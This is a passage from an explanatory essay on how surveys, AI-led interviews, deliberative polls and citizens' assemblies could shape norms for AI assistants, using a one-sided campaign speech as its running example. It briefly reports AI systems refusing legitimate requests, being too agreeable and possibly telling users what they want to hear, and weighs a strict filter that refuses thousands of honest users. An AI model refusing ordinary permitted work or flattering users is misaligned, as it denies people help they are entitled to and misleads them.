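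The headline trust figure of 58% needs the same caution. It is probably too high for the world as a whole, because people who confide in a chatbot every week are likely to trust it more than people who have never tried one. The findings are better read as the views of internet users in many countries who are already fairly familiar with AI. Their views are still useful, and seven rounds in a year can show changes that an annual survey would miss, if the Project recruits people the same way each time.

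Nor can one round say much about a particular country, since the eighth had only about 16 participants per country on average.

### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, using 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, calls the study probably the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever.

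Anthropic's researchers set the goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews participants in their language, asking everyone the same questions but adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Finally, Claude helps analyse the transcripts under the researchers' supervision.

Participants answered questions about what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether anyone could develop AI in ways that went against that vision or their values. Claude sorted each person's main hope into one category but could record several worries per person.

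The largest group, 18.8%, wanted help to do better and more meaningful work. Personal growth (13.7%) and managing daily life (13.5%) came next. In response to follow-up questions, some people who had first asked for faster emails said they wanted more time with their families. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the request for faster emails. About 81% said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted.

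The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by its effects on jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human control over decisions (21.9%). In 11.7% of interviews, people said AI was too restricted, for example because it blocked legitimate requests, and in 10.8% they complained that it was too agreeable and failed to push back.

A developer could act on both complaints by making an assistant refuse less often and disagree more. For example, it might write the speech for Candidate X and then point out which of the speech's claims are false. But the categories don't show which refusals annoyed people, and someone who objects to a refusal to discuss medicine may be happy with a refusal to write propaganda. Only 3% raised democracy or political integrity, but this is weak evidence of how much people care about political persuasion, because none of the main questions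 mentioned it.

### Regional differences among the interviewees

Claude also rated each person's overall view of AI on a seven-point scale, and 67% were positive. People in Africa, South America and much of Asia were more positive than those in Europe and the United States. The share of people without a positive rating ranged from 24.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 35.6% in Western Europe. Anthropic's chart labels this group as negative, but it seems to include neutral people.

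The worries varied more. In North America, 18% raised gaps in AI governance, compared with 12% in East Asia, where more people (18%) worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. Anthropic concludes that the West worries about who controls AI and East Asia about what using it does to a person. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if Claude applied its categories differently to Korean and English transcripts. Bilingual researchers could check this by coding a random sample of interviews without seeing Claude's labels.

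"East Asia" here mostly means places such as Japan and South Korea. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so few if any respondents came from there, where UNDP's survey found such high trust.

North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 of the interviews, almost half. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied about 2,000, although it has around 15% of the world's people. This imbalance hardly affects the main result, since weighting each region by its population would raise the positive share only from 67% to about 70%.

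### What a company can learn from its own customers

The absence of non-users matters much more, and even account holders who had tried Claude and stopped using it were unlikely to accept an invitation to talk to it for longer. With 80,508 interviews, the margin of error from chance alone would be about a third of a percentage point, but this applies at best to people like those who accepted. The day after publication, Anthropic replaced a claim that 67% of people view AI positively with one about interviewees.

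Anthropic has also surveyed the American public and reports that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Nearly two-thirds of the North Americans whom Claude interviewed were positive about AI. The two questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure how unusual Claude users are, but a company that listened only to the interviews could easily misjudge how much the public trusts it.

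Anthropic also used its own product, Claude, as the interviewer, and participants may have softened their criticism of it out of politeness. Claude then interpreted the answers. In a separate analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic had Claude infer people's occupations and how threatened they felt from what they happened to mention. An outside check would be useful even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because a model trained by one company might consistently classify mild complaints about AI as neutral.

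Anthropic acknowledges that it interviewed active users and asked about hopes before worries, which may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive. It argues that question order can't explain the whole pattern, because the link between hopes and fears was much stronger on some subjects than on others. For instance, people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. This is a good argument that the interview didn't create the whole pattern, but it doesn't address the absence of non-users from the sample.

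The interviews are most useful for learning people's reasons and finding problems that researchers hadn't anticipated. They show what some users want from AI and what they fear, and a developer can use the complaints about refusals and flattery to decide where to look for bad rules. To learn what rules would be better, Anthropic would have to ask about particular cases.

### How to ask about the speech

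A question that yields a behaviour norm has to describe a situation and offer actions that an assistant could take. For the speech, it might read:

> A computer program can write text when someone asks it to. A person asks the program for a speech that supports one candidate in a national election and leaves out the case for the other candidates. What should the program do?
>
> - Write the speech
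> - Write the speech and add a note that it gives only one side
> - Refuse to write the speech
> - Don't know

The question never mentions AI, so an interviewer could ask it of people who have never heard the term. It doesn't name a candidate, because supporters and opponents would then judge the politician. It also avoids loaded wording, because "Should machines be allowed to spread political propaganda?" and "Should people be free to get help with writing a speech?" could produce opposite majorities in the same country.

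One answer isn't enough to write the norm, however. If most people choose the note, the developer still has to know whether it is a default that the user can switch off or a fixed limit. Researchers could also ask whether the program should leave the note out if the user tells it to.

The developer also needs to know how far the rule extends, which researchers can test by showing randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the request. Half the respondents might read that the speech is for a public meeting, and the other half that it is a letter to one undecided neighbour that plays on his fears. With 1,000 respondents in a country, 500 would answer each version, and a difference of more than about 6 percentage points in the share choosing refusal would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers could also independently vary whether the request comes from a small campaign or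 the governing party, and each comparison would still be between two groups of 500.

The position people imagine themselves in may matter as much. Anthropic asked its users what AI could do for them, which invites them to think as customers. A survey could instead ask half its respondents to imagine being voters who hear the speech without knowing that AI wrote it. If people who imagined requesting the speech wanted AI to write it, but those who imagined hearing it did not, a developer would learn that people's answers depend on the position they imagine, which a question about trust could not reveal.

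Gallup could ask people in more than 140 countries a question like this. Global Dialogues could also collect answers that weren't on the list, and an interviewer like Anthropic's could ask why someone chose to refuse and whether she would feel the same if the speech were for her own candidate. But a telephone respondent would have perhaps half a minute to answer a question she had never considered. She would not have heard from a campaigner who can't afford a speechwriter, or from anyone who knows how well such speeches work.

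## What changes when people in several countries deliberate first?

In a *deliberative poll*, that telephone respondent would have a weekend to consider the question instead of half a minute. Researchers survey a sample of people, let them learn about and discuss a question, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s to estimate what a public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. He now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Since 2023, the lab has asked people in nine countries how AI systems should behave, mostly in forums organised with Meta.

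In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab justifies deliberation by arguing that the public's understanding lags well behind the technology that companies are developing.

### How a deliberative poll works

The lab's October 2023 forum on chatbots shows each step. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the polling company YouGov first interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov used its online panels instead of the ideal, a random sample, and corrected the results with weights. About a third, 5,476 people, were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a *control group*, which would answer the questionnaires without deliberating.

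In the first questionnaire, people rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Participants then received briefing materials with arguments for and against the 38 proposals on the agenda. An advisory committee had checked these materials.

Over a weekend, participants met by video in 166 groups of ten, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

 

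Software moderated these small video meetings. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the proposals. Each group also agreed on questions, which panels of experts with competing views answered in larger sessions. Afterwards, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second questionnaire.

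In a poll about the speech for Candidate X, participants would read arguments for helping a small campaign and against mass-produced persuasion. They could then ask an election official how well such speeches work. The result would be a count of their individual answers, rather than the joint recommendations that members of a citizens' assembly write.

The control group matters because opinions can change without deliberation, for instance after a news story. Researchers therefore subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

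> effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

### What people wanted from chatbots

Most of the 2023 proposals were norms for how a model should behave. The table gives the percentage in favour of six of them before and after deliberation, as Chang and colleagues report.

| A chatbot should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
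| Say that it is a bot in every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Be as human-like as possible, even if the user doesn't know | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Be as human-like as possible, if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Use past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations, if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
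| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

An ordinary survey could have misled a developer about how often Americans want a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. Before deliberating, their most popular choice was a reminder in every reply. Afterwards, that option fell to third, behind a single notice at registration (39%) and periodic reminders (37%). Hardly anyone in any country thought disclosure was unnecessary, but no option for how often to disclose won a majority anywhere.

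Deliberation usually strengthened an existing majority. Spain was the main exception. When asked simply whether chatbots should be human-like, 38% of Spanish participants said yes before deliberating and 54% said yes afterwards. About half of this increase was matched by a fall in opposition, and the rest by a fall in the share who were undecided or in the middle.

The forum also went further than Global Dialogues on romance by asking whether chatbots should be limited to friendship. Roughly three-quarters of participants in each country said they should. But 64% of Brazilian participants also agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law. Since 78% of them supported the friendship limit, at least 42% must have supported both. Even after a weekend of discussion, people can endorse two rules that a developer would struggle to follow at once.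 Asking participants to choose between the two would have been more informative.

None of the twelve topics was political persuasion. The closest was whether people could use a chatbot to help with a relationship without the other person knowing. After deliberating, majorities in all four countries opposed this, from 52% in Brazil to 67% in Spain. The other person, like the neighbour who receives a persuasive letter, is not the chatbot's customer. People might therefore also want labels on machine-written campaign letters, but courtship and campaigning differ enough that someone would need to ask them about campaign letters directly.

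### Agents that ask first

In October 2024 the lab moved on to *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of another 1,033 people. The five countries averaged about 177 participants each, so the margin of error for one country would be about 7 percentage points even in a perfect random sample.

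Meta reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users have transparency and control. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, is more useful to a developer. It reports that, of the 19 proposals, participants preferred those that let users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than making memory a default or asking only once. A developer who read only Meta's summary might instead switch memory on for everyone and let users turn it off.

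They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. An assistant that followed this norm might ask who would hear the speech for Candidate X, and learn whether the user was addressing a public meeting or one anxious neighbour.

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 involved 503 people in India and the United States. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists six companies that took part: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had safeguards, such as getting the user's approval before completing an action.

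Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, but wanted agents to ask about that culture rather than infer it from location or language. An assistant following this norm would not assume that a user in Poland wanted a speech in the usual Polish style.

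Results from a separate Meta forum that month, on glasses with built-in AI, suggest that being asked for permission is not enough for some people. After deliberating, 86% of the 319 American participants supported glasses that record only when the user tells them to, up from 73% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Only 46% supported glasses that decide what to record but ask first, up from 41%. Support was 16% for glasses that decide and record on their own, although some participants made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled users.

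Opposition to recording without the user's involvement rose from 55% to 73%, while support fell by 2 points. Most of the increase therefore came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. Deliberation seems to have led people to form an opinion more often than to reverse one.

### Is the result an international judgement?

Brazilians and Germans never heard each other's reasons in the 2023 forum. YouGov recruited a separate sample in each country, and participants deliberated in their own languages. Chang and colleagues therefore describe the event as four independent deliberations, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the 2024 forum as five. The subtitle of the lab's announcement nevertheless refers to the views of "the global public", which claims too much for four countries that Meta selected. The lab's earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse was larger, with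 more than 6,300 people in 32 countries.

When each country's group deliberates separately, nobody has to argue in a second language, and no nationality can dominate the discussion. If Germans and Brazilians reach the same conclusion without meeting, neither group can have talked the other into it. This makes their agreement that AI systems should not secretly use past conversations more convincing, although the deliberations were not wholly independent because they shared an agenda.

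Deliberating separately is a disadvantage when countries disagree. One proposal was that chatbots should present the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones. Support fell from 70% to 62% in Brazil and rose from 47% to 55% in Spain, narrowing the gap from 23 points to 7. On human-likeness, the gap between Spain and Germany grew from 4 points to 14, and participants in the two countries had no chance to explain to each other what had changed their minds.

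These forums therefore produced comparable national judgements, which are valuable to a developer with users in all those countries. But they cannot show whether people from different countries who disagree would accept a common rule after hearing each other out. A citizens' assembly with members from many countries at least gives them the chance to discuss one together.

### What a change of opinion shows

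Before-and-after figures tend to overstate the effect of deliberation. The next table shows this for the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know. Changes are on the ten-point scale.

| Country | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
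| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Brazil, deliberation seems to account for the whole change. In the United States, the control group, which read no briefing and joined no discussion, showed more than a third of the same change. The German difference was not statistically significant. Even the largest effect in Germany, 1.01 on support for relying on national sources, came more from a fall in the control group than from a rise among participants.

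Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries, 144 comparisons in all. They found 30 significant differences. If deliberation had no effect, chance would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold, so the forum probably changed some opinions. But most comparisons showed no clear effect.

The true number may be lower, because members of a small group hear the same arguments and influence one another. The lab's *t*-tests treat each person's answers as independent. Researchers can allow for the dependence within groups by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' answers. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the 393 American participants would provide about as much information as 271 independent ones.

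**Learning** is the explanation the lab would presumably prefer, and participants did learn. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or produce false information, rose from 40% to 60% in Germany and from 34% to 50% in the United States. After the event, though, only 37% of American participants could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work.

It is less clear that learning changed their opinions. Brazilians gained the least knowledge on the lab's five questions, yet they showed the largest shift in opinion relative to a control group. Some participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two questionnaires, which may have affected their views as much as the briefing did. A better test would compare people who learned a lot with people in the same country who learned little. Chang and colleagues left the reasons for the changes to later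 reports.

The briefing materials could also have steered people. The lab sensibly gives both sides in the materials, has outsiders check them, and lets participants question experts who disagree. But the advisory committee that checked the materials also supplied many of the experts, so an argument the committee overlooked could be missing from both the materials and the experts' answers. Brazilians and Spaniards moved in opposite directions on international perspectives, which is some evidence that the materials didn't simply push everyone towards one answer.

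Organisers could test how much the briefing influences participants. In a poll on political persuasion, half the groups might receive a briefing that opens with a candidate who can't afford a speechwriter, and the other half one that opens with a flood of machine-written letters. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, a developer would know not to rely heavily on either result.

### Who took part, and what a chatbot can do in ten minutes

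Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed in 2023 went on to deliberate. The same people answered both questionnaires, so dropouts alone could not produce an apparent change in opinion. But people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may respond to arguments differently from those who don't.

Chang and colleagues reply that the participants were highly representative and that the results apply to each country's general population. They point out that participants and the control group began with similar opinions. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups came from the third of interviewees who were interested in the event. A comparison with the nearly 11,000 who weren't interested would have been more informative.

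In Germany, even the two interested groups' initial ratings differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals. Chang and colleagues consider these differences small because both groups were generally on the same side of each question. That is a fair answer about which side Germans were on, but it is less reassuring about how much deliberation changed people's ratings, because many of the initial differences were as large as the effects the lab attributes to deliberation.

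The samples may also have overrepresented chatbot users. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. In most countries users and non-users held similar views, but American users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than American non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Such gaps generally narrowed a little during the forum.

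A later experiment helps separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of talking to other people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six language models, either about policy proposals or about travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 came from the 2023 forum and the rest from earlier deliberative polls on American politics. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The opinions of people who discussed policy tended to move in the same direction as in the original polls, but the researchers found no such pattern among those who talked about travel.

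If ten minutes with a chatbot moves average opinion in roughly the same direction as a weekend with fellow citizens, the arguments themselves probably explain a good part of the change. Talking with other people may still add something, since the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the deliberative polls but not after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear.

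The experiment can't show that the changes were improvements, because it uses deliberative polls as its standard of good influence. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is rooted in Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share its assumptions. They also note that nobody can be neutral when choosing what goes into a briefing.

### The lab's defence of unchanged opinions

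Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also worth reporting, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable, since a developer can have more confidence in opposition to human-like chatbots that don't disclose they are AI if participants still hold that view after a weekend of hearing it challenged. But the argument makes it hard for a deliberative poll to fail, because it treats changed opinions as learning and unchanged ones as considered judgements. Outside checks are therefore especially useful. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the forum data, and the lab is arranging calls to tell past participants the results of their work.

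The views people reach through deliberation can also go out of date. In 2023, 50% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact before they deliberated, and 54% thought so afterwards. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's forum on AI glasses two years later, the figures were 38% and 47%. Even after deliberating, the second group was less positive than the first had been beforehand. A developer who wanted to rely on the 2023 answers about disclosure or memory would need to put the same proposals to a new sample.

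## Can one citizens' assembly represent people across the world?

Participants in Stanford's deliberative polls never had to agree on anything, whereas members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations together, usually after meeting for much longer than a weekend.

A joint text can contain rules that no organiser thought of. An assembly on political persuasion might recommend that an assistant write the speech for Candidate X, tell the user once that it is one-sided, and refuse to tailor it to a particular voter. A developer could turn this recommendation into a norm more easily than three percentages, because it includes conditions and exceptions. But a joint text can hide how many members objected, and much depends on who drafts it.

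### How the 2021 Global Assembly worked

The Global Assembly, which had found its 100 members by drawing points on a map, asked them how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They met on Zoom between October and December 2021, mostly in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator, a notetaker and the members' hosts or interpreters. The groups met in at least ten time slots, and everyone came together on Saturdays at noon UTC. The assembly's process plans list 98 participants and 20 sessions. Each member received 600 US dollars, or about $9 for each of the 68 hours, not counting travel and preparation.

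According to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, members spent the first two weeks learning about the crisis, hearing from experts and agreeing on principles for their discussions. In the last ten days of October they drafted the *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*. Editors combined what the groups had said, and members approved the draft by majority vote. Some members read it out by video on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Members then followed the conference online, revised the Declaration in December and voted again to approve the final version.

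Local hosts did much of the work that made this possible. They found interpreters, lent members tablets and microphones, and kept their offices open late for people with no internet at home. One host sent live translations by WhatsApp, and another gave a member vitamins out of worry that late sessions and early shifts would ruin the member's health.

The poorest members probably could not have taken part without this help, but it also gave hosts a lot of power. The same host might recruit a member, explain the experts' material to them and hand over their pay. Curato and colleagues found isolated cases in which members never received their full pay or hosts failed to pass on money for equipment. The Assembly had no independent board to hear complaints.

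### Interpretation and unequal time

Members spoke at least 13 languages, and the organisers used English as the working language. Experts gave evidence in English and facilitators worked from an English script, so most members depended on an interpreter to follow the discussion and contribute to it.

The quality of interpretation varied. Some members told long stories that interpreters reduced to one sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi heard an interpreter give opinions that the speaker had not expressed. In an assembly on AI persuasion, a one-sentence summary could easily lose the difference between refusing to write a speech and writing it with a warning.

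Several members felt intimidated because they didn't speak English, and said that English speakers seemed more confident and dominant. In mid-November the organisers asked members to compare the Declaration with the results of COP26, using a spreadsheet with automatic translations. One English-speaking member, who had already followed the news in English, thought it unfair to expect an immediate answer from people seeing the material for the first time. The facilitator gave the group more time.

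Although members received equal pay, taking part was harder for some than for others. Evening sessions suited people with office jobs, but not everyone has a free or safe evening. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to join her host and interpreter, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the interpreter to come to them, because travelling would have meant breaking a curfew.

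Curato and colleagues deliberately focused their interviews on disadvantaged members, so these stories probably make the Assembly sound harder than it was for the average member. Those members are still the right people to ask whether a global assembly is open to everyone. The evaluation also drew on surveys, transcripts and direct observation, but Curato's research centre was one of the Assembly's founding partners.

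### Learning without much argument

Members learned from the Assembly, and 97% of respondents to the evaluators' survey called the experience very or quite valuable. But many treated it as a class, with the facilitator as the teacher and the experts as the source of correct answers. Most expert testimony came as recorded video, which members couldn't question. Curato and colleagues saw some disagreement, for example about how quickly to phase out coal, but on the whole members gave each other few reasons for their views.

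Politeness also limited the discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to raise a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island but kept quiet to avoid hurting a Chinese member's feelings. The assembly therefore missed a rare chance for people from different countries to discuss such a conflict face to face.

The members also avoided some difficult details. One of their main recommendations was to make severe environmental destruction, or *ecocide*, a crime. They argued that this was fair, without looking closely at how such a law would work or whether it would be effective. An assembly on AI could make the same mistake by agreeing that assistants must not manipulate voters without deciding whether the speech for Candidate X counts as manipulation.

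Some opinions hardly came up in the discussions. At recruitment, 32 of the 100 members said that climate change was not a global crisis. About six in seven randomly formed groups of five would have included at least one of these people. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. This may be partly because the recruitment question was poor. Someone can take climate change seriously and still dislike the word "crisis", and many members didn't know enough about the subject to give a meaningful answer.

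The experts' agenda probably mattered too. The committee that advised on the evidence chose to concentrate on what people could do within five years, so it set aside *degrowth*, the view that rich economies should deliberately shrink, in favour of topics such as overconsumption. Members seldom raised ideas like degrowth themselves. Curato and colleagues only conjecture that the agenda contributed to this, but the conjecture is plausible.

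Missing opinions are a more serious problem for an assembly than for a survey. Even with a perfect lottery, a vote among 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 55 members voted to let assistants write the speech, fewer than half of the world's people might agree. The members would also have spent weeks hearing evidence that nobody else had heard. Their vote is a poor measure of world opinion, and the assembly's value lies mostly in the reasons members give and the compromises they find. Having the right number of Indians and farmers will not make up for having nobody who argues for the small campaign with no speechwriter.

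### Who held power, and what the Declaration changed

About 85% of the Assembly's members came from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of what Curato and colleagues call the majority world. Of the ten people in the group that ran it, six were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia. This group chose the subject, raised the money and made the final decisions, while the regional organisers who supported the hosts were mostly limited to giving feedback. One regional organiser complained that they were the face of the Assembly but had no part in its decisions.

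No government or UN body had commissioned the Assembly, so nobody had to respond to the Declaration. The organisers won public support from the UN Secretary-General, and the Assembly featured in seven events at COP26, five in the area reserved for accredited participants, but outside the negotiations, and two in the public area. Curato and colleagues counted 56 English-language news articles about the Assembly online, nearly all favourable, but found little evidence that it influenced climate policy.

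The organisers had partly chosen this position. They expected institutions to ignore the members' recommendations and preferred to stay independent of those institutions. They were also short of time and had more experience of running citizen discussions than of influencing climate negotiations. Members presented a draft at COP26 because the conference took place before they had finished.

The effect on members was easier to see. Some began recycling or campaigning locally, and one went to work for an environmental organisation. But most members had hoped for more, and a substantial majority did not feel that world leaders had addressed the issues that mattered to their communities.

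The assembly was less likely to influence negotiations because its question was so broad. An assembly asked how humanity should respond to the whole climate crisis will naturally produce broad principles, which negotiators can praise without changing their positions. Curato and colleagues suggest that a future assembly could focus on a single item under negotiation. For AI, the equivalent would be a single norm, such as what an assistant should do when someone asks for a one-sided speech.

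### The permanent assembly and its plans for AI

Campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, alongside the UN's Summit of the Future, with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among others. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that it would begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. Patel directs the assembly, and Wilson runs Iswe, the organisation working to establish it.

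The assembly that met in early 2026 was about food and climate. It had 105 members from more than 60 countries and supported the Brazilian presidency of COP30, the UN climate conference held in November 2025. *Climate and food from a global perspective*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies, lists 14 three-hour online sessions between 17 January and 14 March, a total of 42 hours, compared with 68 in 2021. The conference was over before the assembly met, so members could not affect its negotiations, although Brazil still held the presidency.

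Some of the design seems to respond to the problems of 2021. The lottery slightly favoured regions threatened by climate change, after the 2021 lottery missed the Pacific islands and Haiti. The organisers also asked what changes, "if any", people should make to the way they grow, share, eat and use food, so members could answer that none were needed. Before drafting, members had to consider who would lose from each approach and how to limit the harm.

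The members produced 22 "Calls to Action". Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, the organisers' own account, describes them questioning and challenging one another until they reached consensus. That would be a clear improvement on 2021, but agreement among 105 people could also reflect politeness. An outside evaluator would need to examine the discussions to tell which.

Global Citizens' Assembly lists AI governance among its topics. Deliberations on AI were planned for early 2026, but the organisers' account of their global assemblies covers only food and climate, so the AI deliberations seem to have been postponed or dropped. Even if they go ahead, they could easily focus on AI policy rather than on how AI systems should behave.

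### Five designs for consulting the world about AI

There are other options besides an assembly of 100 people. In 2024 Connected by Data, an organisation that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, held interviews and workshops about how a global assembly on AI could work. *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* describes this as a joint project with Iswe, so some of the people comparing the options were already trying to establish one of them. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, the resulting paper by Davies, nevertheless sets out five designs, with the strengths and weaknesses of each.

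The table compares them on four points. The entries are rough judgements, because costs depend heavily on the number of languages and the length of the process.

| Design | Cost | Depth of discussion | Reach | Likely recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens review AI summits or scientific reports | Medium | High, but within someone else's agenda | One small group | The summit's hosts or the report's authors |
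| Independent global assembly on AI | High | High | About 100 people from many countries | None, unless an institution agrees in advance |
| Series of dialogues in different countries | Low for each, high in total | Medium | Potentially thousands of people | Local authorities and the central organiser |
| Online collective intelligence process | Low per person | Low | Thousands of internet users | Whoever commissions it |
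| AI topic added to another deliberative process | Low | Depends on the process | That process's members | Its existing recipient |

A review would be the easiest way for citizens to be heard, because someone has already called the summit or commissioned the report. Citizens could, for example, respond to the UN scientific panel's findings before governments discuss them. But the summit or report would set their agenda, so a citizens' panel reviewing the UN's first Dialogue might never discuss the speech for Candidate X.

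An independent assembly could focus on that question. It would cost more, since it would need its own lottery, hosts, interpreters and facilitators. The organisers would also have to find someone willing to receive the result, and the 2021 Assembly shows the risk of leaving this until the end.

Dialogues in different countries let people speak their own language and meet at sensible hours. Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen discussions, took this approach in its project We, the Internet, in which partners in many countries held discussions about the future of the internet. According to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (2026), Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques spoke about the project at the March 2026 meeting that began work on a Citizens' Track for the UN's Dialogue. The 2021 Global Assembly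 also provided learning materials that anyone could use to hold a community assembly alongside its main group. But as in Stanford's national forums, people in different countries who disagree never meet, and someone else has to combine their conclusions.

The online option would work much like Global Dialogues, with the same speed and the same gaps in who takes part. Participants would also have little chance to question experts.

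If a suitable process already exists, adding AI to its agenda is probably the best value for money. Its organisers have already paid for recruitment and built a relationship with whoever receives the results. The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, for example, could give a few of its sessions to AI. But members recruited to discuss food might get only one rushed afternoon on AI.

For the persuasion norm, separate dialogues in different countries seem the best place to start. They would show whether people disagree enough to justify the expense of bringing some of them together. If Kenyans and Poles independently arrived at the same rule, for example, they wouldn't need an assembly to reconcile them.

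### Which questions suit an assembly?

Citizens' assemblies are good at questions of value and acceptable risk, because technical training doesn't settle them. It is better to divide questions by the kind of knowledge they require than by how detailed they are. One adviser to the 2021 Assembly thought members could offer "moral guidance" but could not go into detailed policy. That goes a little too far, because ordinary people can judge details that concern what they value, and the vague Declaration suggests that general guidance is not much use.

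Suppose a developer's rules forbid letters that play on a particular voter's fears, but during an election its assistant writes thousands of them. The users might have disguised their requests, or the training might have failed. To find out which, investigators would need the conversation records, access to the model and people who know how the company trained it. A citizens' assembly would be a bad way to settle the question, because its members could spend 68 hours on it and still have to take an engineer's word for the answer.

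Once engineers have found the cause, they may face a choice that is not technical. For example, the assistant might receive 1,000 requests for manipulative letters and 100,000 for honest ones. A strict filter would stop 95% of the manipulative letters but also 10% of the honest ones. A looser filter would stop 80% of the manipulative letters and 2% of the honest ones.

| Filter | Manipulative letters written | Honest requests refused |
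|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 10,000 |
| Looser | 200 | 2,000 |

The strict filter stops another 150 manipulative letters but turns away another 8,000 honest users, about 53 for each additional letter it stops. Engineers can estimate these figures, but they have no special authority to decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. An assembly could weigh the harm to a frightened voter against the harm to thousands of people who wanted ordinary help, and consider whether most of those refused would be small campaigns.

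Facts and values are harder to separate than this example suggests. Before an engineer can count manipulative letters, somebody has to decide which letters are manipulative, and that is partly a judgement about values. Engineers also decide which options to show. If they offer only two filters, members can't choose a third option, such as letting refused users appeal to a person. The 2021 experts narrowed the climate discussion with a five-year horizon, and a company's engineers could narrow a discussion of AI without meaning to. So members should be able to question the experts, ask for other options and hear from people who don't work for the developer.

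### Would local assemblies do better?

Local assemblies would avoid many of the problems of 2021. Members would share a language and a time zone. They would know what election campaigns are like in their country and which laws already apply. They could also address a government with the power to act.

In early 2024, for example, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe, as part of its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. Connected by Data notes that this was the first citizens' assembly tied to such a presidency. Belgium therefore convened the assembly while also chairing most meetings of EU ministers, whereas the Global Assembly never had a recipient in that position.

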